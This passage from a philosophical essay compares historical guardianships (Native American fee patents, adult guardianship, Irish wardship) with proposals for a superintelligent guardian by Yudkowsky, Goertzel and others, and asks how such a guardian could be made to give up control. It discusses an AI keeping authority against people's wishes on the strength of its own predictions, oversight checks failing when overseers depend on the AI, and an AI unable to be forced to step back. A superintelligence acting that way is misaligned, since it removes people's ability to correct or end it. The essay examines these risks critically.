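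Lane's successor abolished the commissions in November 1920. By then three Coeur d'Alene men, Morris Antelope, Philip Wildshoe and Anasta Smo, had spent years refusing to accept their patents or pay the taxes. A superintendent told them that if every Indian in the country met in council for a year, it wouldn't change the law. But in 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that no title had passed to people who had neither applied for a patent nor accepted one. The government, their guardian, had brought the case on their behalf, so one part of it helped to overrule another. Officials still required everyone else to prove they had protested, and those who had mortgaged their land generally got nothing back. Congress ended the policy of dividing reservations in 1934 and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely.

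### Guardianship of adults today

Courts now appoint guardians for adults with conditions such as dementia, brain injuries, serious mental illness and intellectual disabilities. Some of these wards can't manage alone, which was never true of the colonised peoples as a whole. *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018) says that guardianship usually lasts for life and that courts rarely restore a ward's rights. Nobody knows how rarely, but the best figure is from an American Bar Association study, which found 275 terminations in four states over three years, or about 23 per state each year.

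The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) estimates that 30,400 adults there had private guardians in August 2024. If 23 of them regained their rights each year, that would be about one in 1,300. This is only a rough illustration because states differ in size and the study may have missed cases. Many wards will never recover, but old age explains less of the low number than one might expect. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that 31,080 Minnesotans were under guardianship, of whom 22,820 were under sixty-five.

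A judge formally decides whether a ward is ready for independence, but Minnesota's judges depend mostly on what the guardian tells them. One guardian told the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor that a guardian who was "screwing up" wouldn't put it in the annual report. The office recommended regular reviews, including of whether each guardianship was still necessary. According to its *Recommendation Updates*, the courts agreed that more review would help but hadn't started it because they lacked staff and resources.

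A ward who wants to be free therefore usually has to begin the process herself. Wood and Pogach found that only twelve states guaranteed her a lawyer. Elsewhere she may have to hire one, although a court has already found her unable to make her own decisions. Eight states required her to prove her case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard. Some guardians oppose her because they would lose money, and others because they fear someone will exploit her. In Minnesota, however, guardianships of people under thirty that began after August 2020 end automatically after six years unless somebody files a new petition, according to Volunteers of America's *Terminating or Modifying Guardianship*.

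Ireland has tried to discharge all its adult wards. Until 2023, its courts could make an adult a "ward of court" under an 1871 lunacy law and make decisions for them based on their best interests. A new law took effect that April and gave the courts three years to do this. The National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026) reports that the official list had 2,173 names, including 277 people who had already died. By November 2025, the courts had discharged 250 people, and another 210 had died waiting. The Law Society of Ireland's *Looming wardship deadline can’t be met without disruption* (2026) reports that about 1,400 wards had still not been discharged in March 2026. Parliament then let the High Court extend the deadline for individual wards. The government had proposed October 2027 as the final limit.

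The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026) links this delay, which had little to do with greed, to worries about money that the courts had managed. Relatives told the Authority that they feared for the wards' savings. RTÉ (2024) reported that a group of families called the compulsory exit grossly unfair. A senior judge told The Irish Times (2025) that he opposed forcing people out because it was "pretty incongruous" to have to force people "to restore their autonomy".

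He has a point, but the wards' reluctance is hard to interpret, because wardship itself may have caused it. Several told the Authority that wardship had infantilised them, and some said they had never had the chance, as their peers had, to make decisions and learn from the results. They resemble the people Kant described, whose guardians had never let them try to walk. Many of those still waiting to leave were nervous about their ability to decide, and the few interviewees who had left wardship described both freedom and fear.

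Discharge seldom leaves a person to decide everything alone. Of the first 250 people discharged, 33 left with no formal support and 22 with a co-decision-maker, who decides jointly with them. The other 195 got a representative, who decides for them but must, as far as practicable, follow what the person wants rather than a judgement about their best interests. This is a real change in the guardian's job, though a representative could easily go back to deciding by best interests. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that, in one case, Ireland's highest court found that the High Court had misapplied the law's principles in appointing a representative for a young woman.

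Under "supported decision-making", a disabled person chooses people she trusts to explain her options, then decides for herself. Jamie Beck, a 27-year-old woman, was the first person in Indiana to end a guardianship this way. She showed the court that with this help she no longer met the legal definition of incompetence. Howard Cohen had proposed something similar for children, and Beck's case shows that a court can assess what a ward can do with help rather than alone.

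### Selfish guardians and kind ones

Much of this history may not apply to a kind superintelligence, because it wouldn't want Omaha farmland or an air base in Iraq. It would also know more than Wise did. It could predict which owners would lose their land to taxes and check on them afterwards.

However, good intentions didn't reliably protect these wards. McDonnell calls Lane's policy well-intentioned, and Lane believed people would grow stronger if they had to support themselves. Many of the Irish relatives who held back were trying to protect someone they loved. Guardians who mean well can release people too early because they believe in hardship, or too late because they can picture a ruined ward more easily than a wasted life. A superintelligence would predict the results better, but knowing the odds doesn't settle whether a risk is worth taking, as with Ines at the pass.

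The other difference is that the colonisers' claim to superiority was false. They had better weapons and often more schooling, and they mistook this for better minds. This is a good reason to distrust people who claim authority on the grounds that they are wiser, but a weaker reason to distrust a superintelligence, whose abilities anyone could test. The mandate governments also made a mistake that they could have made even if they had been superior. They believed they could run a country better than its people could, and concluded that its people couldn't run it well enough. A superintelligence could make the same mistake about people who manage perfectly well.

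The way these guardianships ended is more worrying. Indians and Tanganyikans organised, former colonies outvoted their old rulers, Antelope and his friends found a court that could overrule the Indian Office, and the Irish parliament set the courts a deadline. Each time, someone other than the officials in charge had enough power to make those officials change course. If a superintelligence controlled armies, courts and the economy, there might be nobody with that power. History can't rule out that a kind superintelligence would give up control of its own accord, because there has never been such a guardian, but it gives little reason to expect a guardian to notice its own mistakes about whether its wards are ready.

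The fee patents are also evidence against the view that the superintelligence should simply leave. People who had relied on it for medicine or for protection from engineered viruses could be much worse off the next day, as Tsomah was. But her patent took away her protection along with her guardian, and the two can be separated. In 1924 Congress made all Native Americans born in the country citizens without ending the trusts on their land. Congress kept a great deal of power over them, so this was a poor sort of release, but it showed that people could gain the standing of adults without losing their protection.

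## How an end to guardianship could be built in

The officials who released landowners such as Tsomah worked out their standards as they went along. The designers of a superintelligence could settle the terms of release before it had any authority, and so build a guardian that raised humanity and then stepped back. They would have to decide at least six things:

- **Standard:** what people must be able to do before the guardian lets go.
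- **Judge:** who decides whether they have met the standard.
- **Scope:** whether release comes one area of life at a time or all at once.
- **Default:** what happens when the judges disagree.
- **Reversal:** whether anyone can undo a release that goes badly.
- **Upbringing:** what the guardian does in the meantime to make people more capable.

These choices affect one another. For example, if people can undo a release, releasing them too early does less damage, so the standard for release can be lower. Releasing people one area at a time, as Schapiro's domains of discretion suggest, lets them practise where mistakes do little harm. But this works only if the areas are really separate, and a guardian that still controlled everyone's food and medicine would influence most other areas too.

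### Growing up in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, and act on that. He gave the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition".

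The machine would find humanity's volition by predicting what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be and "had grown up farther together". Under the last condition, it would model how people change one another by living and arguing together, instead of modelling each person in isolation. It would act only where the resulting wishes largely agreed, and leave options open where humanity had not yet decided.

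Yudkowsky doesn't think people should treat their friends this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because humans guess badly at each other's deeper wishes and enjoy meddling. Yudkowsky notes that society makes an exception for parents and children. The superintelligence he describes could go further than a friend, so it would have something like the permission society gives parents.

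A reader put a mild form of the permanent childhood objection to Yudkowsky. Whether or not the machine was a "parent", she wrote, it would solve humanity's problems from outside, when humanity could be growing able to solve them itself. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted the machine to run things for a while, "to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". He expected a gradual change to direct voting. In his example, Fred wants a diamond. Once Fred knows where it is, his decision and his volition are the same, and the machine follows both by doing what he asks. As people's decisions came to match their volitions, their votes would decide more and more, without a separate clause to end the guardianship.

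This standard compares Ines with a wiser version of herself, so she doesn't have to match a mind that scores 1,000. It differs from both sufficient and comparative competence. She might do well by it at the winter pass, since she already knows the odds and a better-informed Ines could easily want to go too.

But the prediction of a wiser Ines may keep moving forward as she ages. Yudkowsky describes the prediction as roughly what would happen if someone received new knowledge, thought for a year and then grew up for another fifty. If the machine always predicted fifty years ahead, Ines at forty would have to agree with her predicted self at ninety, and Ines at ninety with her predicted self at a hundred and forty. She would qualify only once her opinions had settled. Designers could avoid this by limiting how far ahead the machine may predict.

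A bigger difficulty is that the machine that holds the authority is also the judge, since it calculates the volition. Yudkowsky's safeguards would require a young AI to stop or call a programmer if it found humanity's wishes too chaotic to predict. If people's predicted wishes were against the whole arrangement, the AI would replace itself or shut down. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before it took effect and could only approve or reject it.

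None of these helps a living majority that wants to be free of the machine if the machine predicts that they will regret it. Dworkin's parent at least has to wait for the grown child's judgment, but this guardian would act on its own prediction of that judgment. The prediction would be easy to get right if the guardian also shaped the people whose approval it was predicting.

Yudkowsky thought the machine should neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning, since people who could ask it for answers would stop working out their own philosophies. This is a sensible way to protect their judgement, but it also means nobody can check the machine's reasons for deciding that people aren't ready for independence. A better machine might say nothing about how to live but publish its full reasons whenever it refused to end the guardianship.

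### Help that leaves people something to do

About five years later, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on Fun Theory, which asks what kind of future people would enjoy living in. *Free to Optimize* describes being raised by parents as the closest thing humans know to being looked after by something much more intelligent. Human parents can't predict the future or steer a child very precisely, so they leave her plenty to do for herself. Even so, some children with enormous trust funds never become strong. A superintelligence could leave people far less to do for themselves.

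The essay imagines an AI that wants a man to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 on his own, so it gives him $250. Although he earned 99.975 per cent of the money, his work made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given him the whole million if it had expected him to earn nothing. An AI that instead gave everyone a million and left them alone would help him much more and control his life less. He would have $1,999,750, and every dollar he earned would add to his total.

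A guardian that wants its wards to grow up should help in ways that leave their choices with consequences. Yudkowsky suggests a world with better background rules that are the same for everyone and simple enough to learn. People building aeroplanes learn how gravity works and design for it, rather than praying for an exception. He had already proposed such rules in 2004, when he gave the fact that people age, weaken and die as an example of an existing rule he wanted to replace.

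Simple rules would also help with Wikler's problem, in which ordinary adults become incompetent because the world gets too complicated for them. Yudkowsky complains that no one can know all of today's law. A superintelligence that kept its rules learnable would keep the threshold for competence from rising.

*31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, contains a test of readiness that nobody has to administer. Dangerous options should be hard to unlock, so that anyone skilled enough to build a gun already knows what happens when she fires it. He writes that once people are strong enough to hurt themselves without help, stopping them may be too much interference.

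Mountains already work a little like this, because beginners can't get far up a steep enough face. The pass doesn't, since Ines at ten could have walked far enough to die there. The test also measures skill but not intentions. A chemist who can make nerve gas has passed it, and her neighbours have good reason to care what she does next. The test seems best suited to risks people take with their own lives.

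### A nanny with a leaving date

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's plan would need astounding breakthroughs and proposed something cruder. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which he considered only mildly superhuman. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and blocking any technology that threatened its work. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything most people would firmly oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

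Goertzel argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, that governments are too slow to prevent it, and that nobody knows how to build a much greater intelligence that is reliably good for people. The Nanny would keep the world stable while humanity worked on that last problem. It would have to give up control within 200 years, a number he admitted was arbitrary. He chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

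With a fixed end date, nobody has to judge whether people are ready. But if people solved the problem after twenty years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel answers that they would be having a pretty good time. If they hadn't solved it after 200 years, they could launch the Nanny again. Several generations could live and die as wards, unless the Nanny ended involuntary death early enough for the first wards to see the guardianship end.

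It also wouldn't leave people in charge. Goertzel's Nanny has to cede control of the world "to a more intelligent AI", so people would then face a larger gap in ability than before. They would at least have had two centuries to work out what kind of AI they wanted, which is a real gain, but choosing the next guardian is a small part of running one's own life. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a journal version of the proposal, even allows for a Nanny that holds off greater intelligence "eternally".

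Goertzel imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it, and replied only "Oops." *Nanny AI* summarises a related criticism from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the Nanny would gain people little time, because they would have to solve those problems before building it. One of the problems is ensuring that a powerful machine gives up control as planned.

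People could also try to give themselves more time before superintelligence arrives. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, add that it is meant to stay reversible. Nobody becomes a ward under this plan, which is a large advantage over the Nanny. But it only postpones the question of guardianship, and people might not use the time to become more capable. Under the plan, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, even with the slowdown.

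### Enhancement as growing up

Children become more capable partly because their brains grow. If people could enhance their own intelligence, humanity might grow up in a fairly literal sense and close the gap with its guardian.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels that superintelligent "Minds" hold together. Its human citizens are rich, healthy and free to enjoy themselves for about four hundred years, after which they usually choose to die. They don't seem to get any smarter in that time. Yudkowsky thinks they should grow into Minds, at a pace that lets them make sense of their new abilities. Until then, he would keep superintelligences off their "playing field", so that humans remain the main characters in their own history.

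A reader pointed out that among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately. That person could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, as the machine had. The reader thought it an odd moral position to hold her back because others weren't ready for anyone so clever. She might also claim authority over the unenhanced, as Wikler's enhanced population does.

According to Goertzel, Hugo de Garis doubts that merging with machines would keep humans important. By the known laws of physics, a grain of sand could compute far more than the whole human race does now. The human part of a combined mind would therefore soon matter very little, and whatever caught up with the superintelligence might retain almost nothing of Ines.

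A guardian that waits for the gap to close may therefore never leave. Designers can prevent this by requiring only that people be competent enough, as most adults already were before any superintelligence existed. People could then accept or refuse enhancement, as they can further education. If the guardian required enhancement, Ines would have to change her brain to regain a freedom she had at forty without it.

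### Yearly reviews and end dates

Suppose people are ready to leave guardianship, and somebody reviews once a year whether to release them. Each year the reviewer wrongly refuses with probability q, regardless of earlier decisions. The probability of exactly n wrong refusals before release is then qⁿ(1 − q), and the average number is q/(1 − q). People wait one extra year on average if q is 0.5, which makes the review no better than a coin toss, and nine extra years if q is 0.9.

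The rule for disagreements can matter more than the quality of the judges. Take three independent judges who each wrongly refuse half the time:

| Rule for release | Chance of a wrong refusal each year | Average number of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can release | 0.125 | 1/7 |
| A majority must agree | 0.5 | 1 |
| All three must agree | 0.875 | 7 |

The same judges keep people waiting forty-nine times as long under the last rule as under the first.

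Reviews can also release people too soon. If people won't be ready for fifty years, and each annual review has a 2 per cent chance of releasing them anyway, the chance that at least one of the fifty reviews releases them too soon is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Frequent reviews and generous rules therefore suit areas where people can recover from a mistake, such as schools, but are more dangerous for the control of engineered viruses.

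A fixed end date limits the delay. If the chance of refusal at each review, q, is 0.9, automatic release after ten refusals reduces the average number of refusals from nine to about 5.9. The date arrives whether or not people are ready, but the guardian doesn't control it, just as a parent doesn't control the age of majority. Reviews could still lead to earlier release.

These averages all assume that each year's mistake is independent of the last, which is hard to believe. A guardian that wrongly refuses people because it misunderstands readiness will probably do the same next year. Suppose nine possible designs in ten wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the time, the tenth does so 99 per cent of the time, and nobody knows which design they have. A single review then goes wrong about 19 per cent of the time, and the formula for independent mistakes gives an average of 0.23 wrongful refusals. The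 true average is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 99, which is 10. Nearly all of it comes from the one bad design, and if that design always refused, its wards would never be released.

Adding more judges may not help. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares a superintelligence with a central bank. A bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them, so one check works when another fails. If the authority is far cleverer than its overseers, every check depends on whether the overseers can tell how well it is doing, so the checks fail together. Three human judges who all relied on the guardian's figures would be much like one judge. Rost allows that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, though they could make the same mistake if their makers had trained them in similar ways.

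One remedy is to treat a refusal as evidence about the examiner as well as the ward. In the example with ten designs, one wrong refusal raises the chance that people have the bad design from 10 per cent to about 52 per cent. People could never be sure that a refusal was wrong, but after two or three refusals it would make sense to change the examiner before asking again.

Another way to build in an end is to reverse the default. The arrangement Rost examines gives a superintelligence authority over a limited field, such as monitoring dangers to human survival, and requires people to reauthorise it periodically. If that authority lapsed whenever people failed to renew it, nobody would have to prove that humanity was ready for it to end. The decision would belong to people even if they renewed it every time out of habit or fear, as voters do with many institutions.

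The human wards could also help write the terms, as *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* recommends for an AI that humans are raising. Humans should settle the standard before they switch the superintelligence on, when they would have the most bargaining power.

### Whether a guardian that could return has left

Suppose the man on the lake tells his ward that she may swim alone, and goes home. He keeps the boat and can fetch her back whenever he likes. A superintelligence that gave up its authority but kept its abilities would be in his position, so its wards might be free only for as long as it chose.

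Rost applies Pettit's theory of freedom and concludes that a lasting gap in ability creates a problem of domination that better institutions can't solve, and that political philosophers would need a new theory to deal with it.

One reply is that power and authority are different. Ines's neighbour may be strong enough to lock her in a cellar, but he has no right to, and nobody thinks she is his ward. However, she is safe from him largely because the police are stronger than he is. The Romans sometimes gave a dictator nearly unlimited power in an emergency, for six months at most. As dictator in 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. There might be nobody who could do the same to a superintelligence.

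If nobody can force the guardian to stay away, it has to be unwilling or unable to return. Rost calls it paradoxical to rely on a machine accepting limits that it could overcome, because building a machine that reliably accepted them would mean having already solved the alignment problem. Much technical research aims to make a machine unable to overcome its limits, but nobody has shown how to do this with a superintelligence. Goertzel tried to limit the problem by forbidding his AI Nanny to increase its own intelligence rapidly, but it would still be far more intelligent than everyone in its care.

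The surest way for a guardian to end its role is to shut itself down permanently, as Yudkowsky's machine would if humanity's predicted wishes required it. But Yudkowsky also warned against designs that include irreversible steps, and dismantling the only guardian might be one, since people could not call it back if release went badly.

As a compromise, people could bring the guardian back for a fixed term in a particular field, much as a patient signs herself into hospital and may sign herself out. The guardian could not bring itself back. Kant accepted short, fixed restrictions of this kind. The weak point is again enforcing the end of the term. A frightened majority might also keep renewing the term over everyone else's objections.

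### Defence without parental authority

People might be ready to run every part of their lives and still be unable to protect themselves from a hostile superintelligence. Goertzel's argument that destruction keeps getting easier still applies after 200 years. If the guardian left, a rival could take over and might be much less kind. As with the LessWrong proposal, preventing catastrophes seems to require a permanent guardian.

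But adults need protection too, and we don't treat them as children because of it. A state that shoots down missiles over Ines's house doesn't thereby gain the right to choose her career or forbid her a walk. A superintelligence could likewise stop outside threats, such as rival AIs and engineered viruses, and give up all its other powers over people. It would leave the winter pass open. This is roughly Mill's distinction between harm to others and risks that people take themselves. It seems the best answer to the objection about rivals, because people can permanently need protection without remaining minors.

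The line is hard to maintain in practice. States mostly defend their citizens against foreign armies, but a guardian would also have to guard against somebody designing a virus in a spare bedroom. Goertzel gave his Nanny worldwide surveillance for this reason. A guardian that watched every home would be very different from a normal defence force, even if it never interfered with anyone harmless. It could watch much less if dangerous projects always needed something bulky or rare, such as a very large data centre, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

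The guardian's job could also grow. Rost expects constant pressure to widen the powers of any authority that does everything better than human institutions do. For instance, healthy people are easier to defend, so somebody might start to count diet as defence. The European Union has a procedure for objecting to this kind of overreach. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object that a draft law oversteps the EU's role, the European Commission must reconsider it. Twelve parliaments reached that threshold in 2012 over a draft law on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said the reason was a lack of political support, and the Commission could have gone ahead. People under a defensive superintelligence would need a version of this procedure that was binding on the superintelligence.

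An army also depends on the people it protects, who can refuse to enlist or to pay for it. A superintelligence with its own factories would need neither soldiers nor taxes, so Sparrow would still call it a master even if its role were purely defensive. Limiting it to that role is a much better answer to the charge of permanent childhood. Ines could cross the pass, lose her savings on the guesthouse and bring up her children to take the same risks, and the guardian would have no more say in any of it than the coastguard has now.
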